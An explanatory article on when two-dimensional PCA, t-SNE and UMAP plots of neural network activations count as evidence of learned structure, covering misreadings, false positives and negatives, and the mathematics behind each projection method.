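# When two-dimensional plots of neural network activations are evidence of learned structure

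## What a plot of activations is used to claim

Researchers who want to know what a neural network has learned often plot its activations, the numbers that parts of the network produce in response to an input. They record the activations of one part of the network for a few thousand inputs, reduce them to two numbers per input, and plot one dot for each input. The dots usually form a pattern, such as separate clumps or a curve, which the researchers interpret as something the network has learned. Such plots appear in research on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), which presents a toolkit for comparing agents trained on Atari games, describes them as common in research on such agents.

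### From a layer to a dot

A small, hypothetical image classifier takes a photograph and labels it as one of ten animals. It computes the label in stages called layers, each of which takes the list of numbers from the previous stage and computes a new list. For each photograph, the last layer before the label produces 512 numbers, which are that layer's activation (many papers say "activation vector"). Running 3,000 photographs through the network gives 3,000 activations, which form a table with 3,000 rows and 512 columns.

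A list of numbers can be read as a position. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, three give a point in a room, and 512 give a point in a space of 512 dimensions, called the full space. Nobody can picture the full space, but a computer can measure distances in it as easily as in a room. The layer's representation of the photographs is the arrangement of the 3,000 activations in this space, that is, which ones are close together and which are far apart.

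Some writers define "representation" more strictly. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as a representation only to the extent that one can reliably read the expected information from it and that changing it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. In the plainer sense, every layer has a representation, even in an untrained network.

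A projection is any method that gives each activation a position in two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and finds the flat view of the full space in which the points spread out most. The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and move the points until close neighbours in the full space are mostly neighbours on the page. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, point out that some distortion is unavoidable unless the data already lay on a two-dimensional surface. There is no particular reason to expect activations with 512 numbers to lie on such a surface.

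People accept the distortion because they are very good at spotting shapes by eye and can't see 512 dimensions directly. Researchers in many other fields use these plots too. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers from 2013 to 2023, outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, that cite at least one of 78 dimensionality reduction methods. The three most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They also read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business closely and found that misreadings of the plots were common.

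### What people see in the dots

The most familiar pattern is clusters, or separate groups of dots, which suggest that the network has sorted its inputs into categories. If the dots are coloured by a quantity, such as the score a game agent expects to reach, a smooth change in colour across the plot is called a gradient and suggests that the network tracks that quantity. Dots in a grid suggest two properties that vary independently. When the inputs have a natural order, as video game frames do, joining the dots in that order gives a path, which people read as the stages the agent goes through.

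*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows PCA plots from many layers of a language model in which the days of the week lie in a circle, as do the months of the year. The obvious interpretation is that the model has learned that the days form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday.

A ring also suggests that positions between the days have meaning, like the positions between three and four on a clock face. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this on short excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday. For every excerpt, it swapped the final word for each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations from each one to remove any effect the preceding text has on all the days alike. It concluded that the preceding text mainly shifts all seven days together and does not systematically rotate any of them into the gaps. The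 seven points do lie on a circle, but at least for ordinary text, the rest of the circle is the reader's inference.

### Four claims in one sentence

Put a plot next to the sentence "the network has learned to tell water animals from land animals", and the sentence makes four separate claims:

1. The pattern exists in the full space. The clumps on the page are also clumps among the 512-number activations.
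2. The pattern tracks a named property on new data. Photographs that played no part in finding the clumps fall on the side that "water" or "land" predicts.
3. Training produced the pattern. It was absent before the network learned anything.
4. The network uses the pattern. If the clumps were different, the answers would be different.

A picture alone cannot establish even the first. But suppose the first is true, and see how little follows from it.

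The activations for the 3,000 animal photographs form two well-separated clumps in the plot. Ducks and seals make up most of one, horses and deer most of the other. The researcher measures distances among the original activations, finds the same gap there, and concludes that the network has a concept of habitat. A colleague then tests new photographs. Ducks on a lawn appear among the horses, and a horse wading in the sea appears among the seals. In the original collection, nearly every water animal had a blue background and nearly every land animal a green one, and the clumps follow background colour. The gap in the activations is real, but the second claim, that the network has a concept of habitat, fails.

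So the researcher makes a weaker claim, that the network has learned to separate blue scenes from green ones. This holds up on new photographs. But the same photographs also form the same two clumps in a network of the same design whose weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) are still random. Blue photographs already differ from green ones in their pixels, and a few layers of random arithmetic may not erase that difference. The third claim fails because the pattern was already in the photographs.

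Suppose instead that the untrained network's activations formed a single blob, so that training did separate the clumps. The fourth claim would still be false if the network made no use of the gap. If the activation of a duck photograph were moved to the other clump and the network finished its calculation, the answer might still be "duck", because the final step relies on other directions among the 512. Perhaps an earlier layer used the background colour and the later layers merely pass it on.

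GPT-2, an older language model, is a real example close to this last case. Like the other language models with rings, it has circular arrangements of days and months, yet *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that it gets only trivial accuracy on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 may use its ring for something, but it does not use it to do calendar arithmetic successfully, although most people would guess from the plot that it does.

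Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because the fourth can be true even when the third is false. If random layers already separate blue scenes from green ones, later layers can learn to use the difference, and the network then uses a pattern that training did not produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists confusing one claim with another among the main ways this kind of research goes wrong. The researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about a different one. In the paper's example, a researcher finds that a concept can be read off from the activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

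The second claim also leaves open what kind of "new data" is meant. New photographs from the same collection would still have fitted the habitat explanation, because their ducks would also have been on water. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a related problem in Transformers, the type of network behind language models. The experimenters trained Transformers on controlled tasks such as matching brackets, simplified their internal states with dimensionality reduction and clustering, and checked how well the simplified versions reproduced the originals' behaviour. The match was consistently better on familiar kinds of data than on tests that required generalisation to new kinds. On the new kinds, sometimes only the original succeeded, and sometimes only the simplified version did. An explanation that fits a network's behaviour on familiar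 inputs may therefore not describe what it does on other kinds.

### A hypothesis or a piece of evidence

Plots are still worth drawing, because they are quick to make and often an excellent way to get ideas. A wrong idea does little harm if somebody tests it. The problem arises when a paper presents the plot that led to an idea as proof of that idea.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking graphic "can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts. They also warn of cherry-picking, which can be unintentional, and of researchers seeing what they already believed in a picture, as in a Rorschach test. Activation plots are open to both problems. For example, a researcher with six layers, three projection methods and five settings for each method can choose from ninety plots, and readers see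 only the one that is published.

Leavitt and Morcos want intuition to remain the starting point, but they ask for a falsifiable hypothesis, one that specifies in advance which result would count against it. For the habitat story, the hypothesis might be that of 500 new photographs, half of them with the animal on the wrong background, at least 90 per cent will fall in the clump that matches the animal's habitat. Photographs of ducks on lawns would have quickly refuted this. Almost any result is compatible with the vaguer claim that "the network organises animals meaningfully", so a plot that agrees with that claim adds very little evidence for it.

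Recent papers still raise this complaint. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers use visualisation at every stage of interpretability work, from forming the first hypothesis to validating results, and warns that claims based on it need further experiments. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to Leavitt and Morcos's criticism and adds that even methods that intervene on the network often lack clear criteria for success and failure.

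Cashman and colleagues found that researchers in the sciences they surveyed first use a plot to check that the data and the projection are sound, and then look for new hypotheses in the same plot. A successful check can easily make those hypotheses seem better supported than they are. If known groups appear where they should, that is mildly reassuring about those groups, but an unexpected additional clump may still be a product of the projection.

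### False positives and false negatives

A plot can mislead by showing a pattern that the full space does not contain (a false positive) or by omitting one that it does contain (a false negative).

Ros and colleagues give a very simple example of a false positive. They scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat plane in three-dimensional space. PCA recovered the plane perfectly, but t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 (the setting that fixes roughly how many neighbours are used for each point) produced patterns that the data did not contain. This should have been an easy case, because the points already lay on a plane and could be drawn in two dimensions without distortion.

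Rerunning t-SNE or UMAP, which both involve chance, reveals only one of the two problems that *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) distinguishes. On some datasets the clusters change from run to run, which a second run would show. On others the projection is extremely stable even though it fits noise, so more runs make the researcher more confident without exposing the problem.

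Even a faithful projection can produce false positives if researchers look in enough places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis of the time. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether many principal components at many layers correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which chance alone passes about one time in twenty. A standard correction for the number of comparisons should remove correlations this weak. A researcher who scrolls through dozens of plots until one shows the colours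 separating has also made dozens of comparisons, usually without counting them.

False negatives get less attention, I suspect because nobody publishes a plot with nothing in it.

The best-documented case comes from experiments that Lampinen and colleagues use to warn neuroscientists. The experimenters trained a small network to report two properties of its input: an easy one that a weighted sum of the input numbers can determine, and a hard one that needs a more complicated calculation. The network made no mistakes on either property with unseen test data. In the layer just before the answer, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance (the overall spread of the activations) and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. PCA picks out the directions with the most variance, so the plot shows neat clusters for the easy property and no visible trace of the hard one.

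*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports these experiments in full and shows that the plot leaves out the hard property. When the experimenters kept only the top two principal components of the activations, the network identified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. t-SNE did somewhat better when there was a single easy property, but when the network had to output enough easy properties, the hard one became difficult to find in the t-SNE plot too.

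The hidden pattern still affected the network's output. Pushing activations along the direction for the hard property could flip the network's answer about that property for every input, and the answer about the easy property changed only when the pushes were extremely large. So a pattern can exist in the full space, track its property on new data and drive the network's output, and still be missing from the plot.

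t-SNE can also hide well-separated clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, failed to show such clusters faithfully in real datasets. A plot without visible clusters is therefore poor evidence that a network has failed to learn something.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, since a failure there can make the harder ones unnecessary. The first step is to learn which clumps t-SNE and UMAP tend to make, and which curves PCA tends to make, from data without any such structure. The second is to redraw the plot with other settings and measure how far it distorts the full space. If the pattern survives, the next step is to test the activations themselves with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the named property from them, using held-out data. The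 analysis should then be repeated on an untrained network. The last step is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Game-playing agents need extra care before any of these checks, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so 3,000 dots may amount to far fewer independent observations.

Someone whose plot shows nothing can go straight to the probe.

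## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP take the same table of activations, which in the animal example has 3,000 rows of 512 numbers, and return two numbers per row. PCA calculates them directly, so the same table gives the same plot every time, except that the plot may be mirrored. t-SNE and UMAP start with a provisional layout and adjust it in hundreds of small steps. They rely mainly on which activations are close neighbours, so distances in their plots mean something different from distances in a PCA plot.

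### PCA

PCA first centres the points on zero by subtracting each column's average from that column. For example, a toy layer that produces two numbers per input might give the activations (13, 8), (7, 2), (11, 4) and (9, 6) for four inputs. The column averages are 10 and 5, so the centred points are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

PCA then computes the covariance matrix, a square table of how much each column varies and how much each pair of columns varies together. With the $n$ centred activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, the toy layer gives

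$$C=\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column has a variance of 5, and the 4 means that the two columns tend to rise and fall together.

The leading directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, that is, the directions $v$ for which $Cv=\lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is the variance of the points along $v$. In the toy layer the points spread most along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 9, and the direction at right angles to it has a variance of 1. The first principal component therefore explains 9/10 of the variance. A real layer with 512 numbers has 512 such directions, and the usual plot shows the top two, which together explain a share of

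$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_{512}}$$

This share is also the fraction of the average squared distance between activations that the plot preserves. If the axis labels give 8 and 4 per cent, the plot omits 88 per cent of that squared distance.

PCA projects the points onto fewer dimensions, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. If we keep only the first component of the toy layer, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) land on the same point, although they are 2.8 apart in the full space. So two points that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but two points that overlap in the plot may be any distance apart.

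In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated 5,000 points in ten well-separated groups, all the same distance apart, and PCA plotted the groups on top of one another. No two-dimensional plot could have preserved those distances, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other. PCA also ranks directions only by variance, which is why it left out the hard property in the experiments with an easy and a hard property.

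### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, point out that linear methods such as PCA mainly keep dissimilar points apart, while for data on a curved surface it usually matters more to keep very similar points together. Their method turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours, once in the full space and once on the page, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible.

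For activations $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probability that $i$ picks $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

This is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on $x_i$ and scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its width $\sigma_i$ is smaller where points are crowded and larger where they are sparse, so that the curve covers enough neighbours in either case.

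The user sets the widths indirectly, by choosing the perplexity. Suppose a point has four neighbours with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy of this distribution, in bits, is

$$H=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}=0.5\cdot 1+0.25\cdot 2+0.125\cdot 3+0.125\cdot 3=1.75$$

and the perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. Four equally likely neighbours would give exactly 4, so perplexity is a kind of effective number of neighbours, in which unlikely ones count for less. For each point, t-SNE searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. van der Maaten and Hinton recommend values between 5 and 50, and most software defaults to 30.

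Because every point gets its own width, the plot contains almost no information about density. Points in a tight bunch of activations and in a loose one all end up with 30 effective neighbours. The formula also removes any constant shared by all the squared distances. Adding $c$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential for point $i$ by $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* builds its main results on this cancellation. For example, distances of 1 and 3 have squares of 1 and 9, and adding 100 to both squares gives distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. The formula gives the same result in both cases, although the far point is three times as far away in the first and only 4 per cent farther in the second.

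The probabilities are lopsided at this stage, because an outlier may be nobody's likely neighbour while still having likely neighbours of its own. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This guarantees that every point, including an outlier, has a noticeable influence on the layout.

On the page, t-SNE uses a different curve. For dots at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$,

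$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE measures similarity on the page with a Student t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. The area around a dot on the page is far too small for all the points that lie at a moderate distance in a space with many dimensions, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. The heavy tails make room by letting those points sit farther away on the page. Leaving aside the scaling sums, a Gaussian similarity $e^{-d^2}$ at distance 2 is about 0.018, and the heavy-tailed curve reaches that value at distance 7.3. For a Gaussian distance of 0.5, the matching distance on the page is 0.53. So t-SNE keeps short distances almost unchanged and stretches moderate ones several times over, and this stretching creates some of the white space between groups.

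The quantity that t-SNE minimises is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE's divergence penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. Suppose three activations A, B and C lie on a line, with B in the middle, and the probabilities, counting each pair once, are 0.49 for A–B, 0.49 for B–C and 0.02 for A–C. If a plot keeps A and B together but moves C far away from both, separating the true neighbours B and C, the values of $q$ for those pairs are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the divergence (with natural logarithms) is 1.24. If a plot instead places the three points in an equilateral triangle, every $q$ is 1/3 and A and C wrongly look like neighbours, but the divergence is 0.32.

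The difference arises because each term in the formula is multiplied by the true probability $p$. For the lost pair B–C, $p$ is large and $q$ is tiny, so its term is $0.49\ln(0.49/0.02)$, or 1.57. For the false pair A–C, $p$ is tiny and the term is slightly negative. The false pair raises the total only because the values of $q$ must add up to 1, so whatever A–C gets is taken away from the two real pairs. When the plot has too little room to place every pair correctly, false neighbours therefore add less to the total than lost ones.

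To find a low divergence, t-SNE uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every dot a small step in the direction that lowers the divergence fastest. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

and van der Maaten and Hinton compare it to a set of springs. Where $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the dots are too far apart and the spring pulls them together. Where it is smaller, the spring pushes them apart.

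In the original version, all the dots start in a small random heap. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by 4, a trick called early exaggeration; current software usually multiplies by 12 for 250 steps. The pulls then dominate, likely neighbours gather into tight bunches, and the empty space between the bunches lets them move past one another before the details settle. Coda and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, describe this phase as approximately a clustering algorithm. Different starting positions can also lead to different final layouts. Because the formula uses only distances on the page, rotating or flipping the finished plot doesn't change its score, so the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning.

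van der Maaten and Hinton tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and the separation of the ten digits was almost perfect. They also measured how often the nearest point has the wrong digit. In the original space of 784 pixel values the error was 5.75 per cent, and on the page, with a variant of t-SNE for large datasets, it was 5.13 per cent. The plot was tidier than the data. That is a good result for a picture, and a reason not to measure how separate the groups are from the plot.

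Researchers also rarely give t-SNE the full activations. Before running t-SNE, van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce every dataset to 30 dimensions, mainly to save computing time, and 50 is also common. If a property lies entirely in the components that PCA dropped, t-SNE can't show it at any perplexity.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, present their method as a piece of applied topology. The program itself is close to t-SNE. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every activation (this $k$ is the setting `n_neighbors`, 15 by default) and gives each of them a strength between 0 and 1:

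$$v_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-d(x_i,x_{\text{nearest}})}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP gives each activation $i$ a link of strength 1 to its nearest neighbour, however far away it is, and 0 to everything outside its $k$ nearest neighbours. It sets the width $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ strengths add up to $\log_2 k$, about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If $i$ gives $j$ strength $a$ and $j$ gives $i$ strength $b$, the link between them gets strength $v_{ij}=a+b-ab$, so 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. These links between nearby activations form a neighbour graph.

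In the plot, UMAP measures the similarity of two dots as $w_{ij}=1/(1+a\,d_{ij}^{2b})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $a$ and $b$ are here constants that set the shape of the curve. When both equal 1, this is the same heavy-tailed curve that t-SNE uses, before scaling. The user controls the constants through `min_dist`, which determines how close neighbouring dots may be. Changing `min_dist` does not change the neighbour graph, so how compact the clumps look depends partly on the user's preference. Raising `n_neighbors` does change the graph by linking each activation to more distant ones, which tends to make the broad arrangement clearer and small groups less distinct.

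The published loss compares the two sets of similarities:

$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\Big]$$

The first part pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Almost all pairs are unlinked, and 3,000 activations make about 4.5 million pairs, so the program uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked dots together, it picks only five other dots at random and pushes the first dot away from them. McInnes and colleagues meant this to save time, but it also has a large effect on the plots.

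### Attraction against repulsion

Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, wrote t-SNE, UMAP and several related methods in the same notation and found that they differ mainly in how strongly they pull compared with how strongly they push. In t-SNE, up to a constant, the gradient for dot $i$ is

$$\sum_j v_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\;-\;\frac{n}{\rho Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2(y_i-y_j)$$

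where $v_{ij}$ is now t-SNE's own neighbour strength, $Z$ is the sum of all the $w$'s, and $\rho$ is the exaggeration factor. Standard t-SNE sets $\rho$ back to 1 after the early phase. Böhm and colleagues set it to other values instead, and any value above 1 weakens the push relative to the pull.

On all 70,000 MNIST digits, $\rho=1$ gave ten separate groups with little white space. At $\rho=4$ the groups shrank, leaving much more white space, and similar digits moved together, with 4, 7 and 9 in one neighbourhood and 3, 5 and 8 in another. This plot looked very much like UMAP's. At $\rho=30$ all the groups were connected. Very high values reproduced Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that uses only attraction. It minimises $\sum v_{ij}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2$ with a constraint on the overall spread so that the dots don't all collapse to one place.

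Stronger attraction preserves fewer neighbours. Neighbour recall, here the share of a point's 15 nearest neighbours that are still among its 15 nearest in the plot, was 0.34 on MNIST for standard t-SNE, 0.12 at $\rho=4$ and 0.06 at $\rho=30$. UMAP's recall was close to that of t-SNE at $\rho=4$. Two dimensions don't have room for all of a point's neighbours, so even standard t-SNE lost two thirds of them, although the KL divergence penalises lost neighbours heavily.

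Böhm and colleagues showed the effect of the extra attraction on a simulated dataset. They sampled 1,000 points from each of 20 round clouds in 50 dimensions and lined the clouds up in a row, so that only a few links in the neighbour graph joined one cloud to the next. From a random start and without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE drew 20 clear islands but lost their order completely. With $\rho=30$, the row came out almost perfectly, but the individual clouds were nearly invisible. The data contain both the clouds and the row, but a reader would report categories from the first plot alone and a continuum from the second.

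UMAP only approximately matches t-SNE with an exaggeration of 4. Across the nine datasets that Böhm and colleagues tested, the exaggeration that best matched UMAP was mostly between 4 and 15, although 4 was always close to the best. The datasets were images and measurements of gene activity in cells, not network activations. But the algorithms receive only a table of numbers, so the balance of forces is unlikely to work differently for activations.

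### What UMAP really minimises

UMAP produces tighter plots than t-SNE, which was puzzling because its published loss implies looser ones. That loss multiplies the repulsion by 1, while the corresponding factor in t-SNE ends up at about 0.01 on MNIST, so UMAP should push points apart about a hundred times harder.

Böhm and colleagues suspected that negative sampling causes the white space in UMAP plots. When they raised the number of random dots pushed away per pull from 5 to 500 or 2,000, the plot grew and the white space shrank. When they also lowered the weight of each push by the same factor, the plot did not change. They then wrote a version of UMAP without negative sampling, and on MNIST it resembled ordinary UMAP only after they cut the weight of the repulsion from 1 to 0.0001.

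Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, then derived the loss that the program minimises on average. The attraction is the published one, but in the repulsion the weight $1-v_{ij}$, which is 1 for almost every pair, becomes

$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $m$ is the number of random dots per pull and $d_i$ is the total strength of point $i$'s links, typically close to $\log_2 k$. For 3,000 activations and default settings this comes to about 0.0065.

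Such a weak push changes the best possible plot. Under the published loss, a link of strength 0.3 should have a similarity of 0.3 on the page. Under the actual loss, the target is $0.3/(0.3+0.0065)$, or 0.98, and for a link of strength 0.9 it is 0.99. The targets therefore show whether two points are neighbours but almost nothing about how close they are. Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on gene data from a worm by reversing the strengths, so that each point's farthest neighbour in the graph got the strongest link and its nearest the weakest. The plot stayed much the same, and they judged it to be, if anything, better. t-SNE behaves similarly. When Böhm and colleagues replaced its fitted probabilities with a yes or no for each pair, the MNIST plot hardly changed.

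It also explains why UMAP failed on an easy dataset. Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring with a visible width, already in two dimensions, and started it from the points' original positions. UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a thin line because it pulled every linked pair as close together as possible. They also calculated the published loss for this plot and for a useless one with all the points infinitely far apart. The useless plot had the lower loss, so UMAP had not been minimising the published loss.

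*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) later partly revised this picture. It showed that negative sampling is more than a shortcut that weakens the push, because it amounts to t-SNE with the sum $Z$ held constant. t-SNE recalculates $Z$ at every step, and it typically ends up between 50 and 100 times the number of points. Negative sampling replaces it with the number of pairs divided by $m$. For MNIST that is about 490 million, against roughly 7 million in t-SNE. Similarities on the page have to be much larger to match such a large constant, which requires the dots to move closer together. By changing the constant, Damrich and colleagues could move gradually from a t-SNE plot to a UMAP plot and beyond.

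The remaining difference from t-SNE is that UMAP's push between two dots grows without limit as they approach each other, which can throw a dot out of its group. The layout still settles only because UMAP shrinks its steps to zero towards the end. Neither the topology nor the elaborate link strengths seem to affect the result much, so UMAP's mathematical foundations are a weak reason to prefer it to t-SNE.

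### Choosing a projection

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP don't use information about which property the researcher cares about. Methods that do include linear discriminant analysis, which takes labelled activations and finds the directions along which the groups' averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Such a projection can reveal a property that PCA leaves out because the property accounts for little of the variance.

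It can also separate meaningless groups. With 512 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can perfectly split up to 513 activations into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss, unless the points are aligned in some special way. The plot is therefore evidence only if it shows held-out data that was not used to find the directions. New activations are easy to plot because they go through the same multiplication as the old ones. PCA can place new activations in the same way, but standard t-SNE places only the points it was run on.

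Böhm and colleagues suggest standard t-SNE for studying small groups and local neighbourhoods, and stronger attraction between neighbouring points for studying gradual change or development over time. Running both t-SNE and UMAP takes little effort, and differences between their plots are informative.

| Method | What it preserves | What may be read from the plot | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
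| PCA | Distances along the two directions with the most variance | Dots far apart are at least that far apart in the full space. Overlap means little, especially when the two axes explain a small share of the variance. | For a first look, for the overall layout, and for placing new data on the same axes |
| t-SNE, standard settings | Some of each point's nearest neighbours (about a third on MNIST) | Which small groups to test. Group size, density, the width of gaps and the axes are not reliable. | When the question is about fine groups |
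| UMAP, or t-SNE with exaggeration of about 4 | Links between neighbouring groups, with fewer exact neighbours (about an eighth on MNIST) | Which groups may adjoin, and which sequences to test. Compactness and thin lines may come from the method. | When the question is about stages or gradual change |
| Projection fitted to a label | Differences that go with the chosen label | On held-out data only: whether the label can be read along these directions. How prominent the property is in the layer remains open. | When there is a named property to test, particularly if PCA shows nothing |

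## Clusters that t-SNE and UMAP create, exaggerate or hide

Mathematicians have proved that if a layer's activations form tight, round groups that lie far apart in the full space, t-SNE will almost certainly draw them as separate clumps. The proofs don't cover the reverse inference, from clumps in a plot to groups in the full space, which is the one people need when they look at a plot.

### What the proofs cover

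Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE strengthens the pull between neighbours. They proved that during this phase each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball on the page. Their main condition is that any two points $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster $C$ have a neighbour probability of at least

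$$p_{ij}\ge\frac{1}{10\,n\,|C|}$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $|C|$ the size of the cluster. If every point spread its probability evenly over its own cluster, each pair would get about $1/(n|C|)$, so the condition asks for at least a tenth of an even share.

Two shrinking clusters could still land on the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) ruled it out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by tracking each cluster's centre as well as its width. They assume that the squared distances inside a cluster are mostly close to some value $b$, and that the squared distance between points in different clusters is at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger cluster's $b$. The same $\gamma$ sets how far the distances inside a cluster may fall below $b$. For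 $n=3{,}000$ activations and $\gamma=1$, points in different clusters have to be about three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Under these assumptions, t-SNE very probably produces a plot in which any two dots from one cluster are at most half as far from each other as either is from any dot outside it.

t-SNE can separate round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions when their centres are only about $d^{1/4}$ apart (ignoring constants and logarithms), although each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 512 dimensions, those distances are 4.8 and 22.6. PCA often cannot separate clouds this close together.

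Real datasets rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked nine datasets, two of them synthetic. On the MNIST digits, at the default perplexity of 30, 65 per cent of the pairs within a cluster fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's threshold. They found that none of the nine datasets met both of Arora and colleagues' conditions for any $\gamma$ they tried. Yet t-SNE separates the MNIST digits almost perfectly, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proofs explain why t-SNE works in an ideal case, but they are little help in interpreting a particular plot of activations.

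Linderman and Steinerberger also state that the number of clumps in the plot equals the number of clusters in the data, but only if the data meet their definition of clustered. Readers often use the plot to find out whether the data are clustered at all.

They also warn that a clustering algorithm may not be an independent check on a t-SNE plot. With suitable settings, t-SNE's early exaggeration phase behaves like spectral clustering, a standard method that finds groups in a neighbour graph. If spectral clustering then finds the same groups as the plot, the agreement may add little evidence that the groups are real.

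### Clumps, sizes and gaps in simulated data

The easiest way to see t-SNE create clusters is to give it data that have none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a 2016 essay in the online machine learning journal Distill, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson used 500 random points from a single round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters.

t-SNE based each point's position in that plot on only about two neighbours. Even in pure noise, some points happen to lie slightly closer together than others, and t-SNE pulls those together while giving almost no weight to the rest. At a perplexity of 30, the clumps disappeared and the points were spread evenly. This is fairly accurate, because random points in 100 dimensions lie at roughly equal distances from each other. A researcher who lowers the perplexity until structure appears will therefore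 find it in almost any data.

Low perplexity can also break up a continuous shape. The Distill essay includes a trefoil knot, a single closed loop in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, three of five runs cut the loop in places where the data have no gap, and the cuts differed between runs. All five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave the same picture, apart from rotations and reflections.

Clump sizes are no more reliable. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them at about the same size, because it evens out differences in density. A tighter clump for horse photographs than for duck photographs is therefore not evidence that the network represents horses more uniformly.

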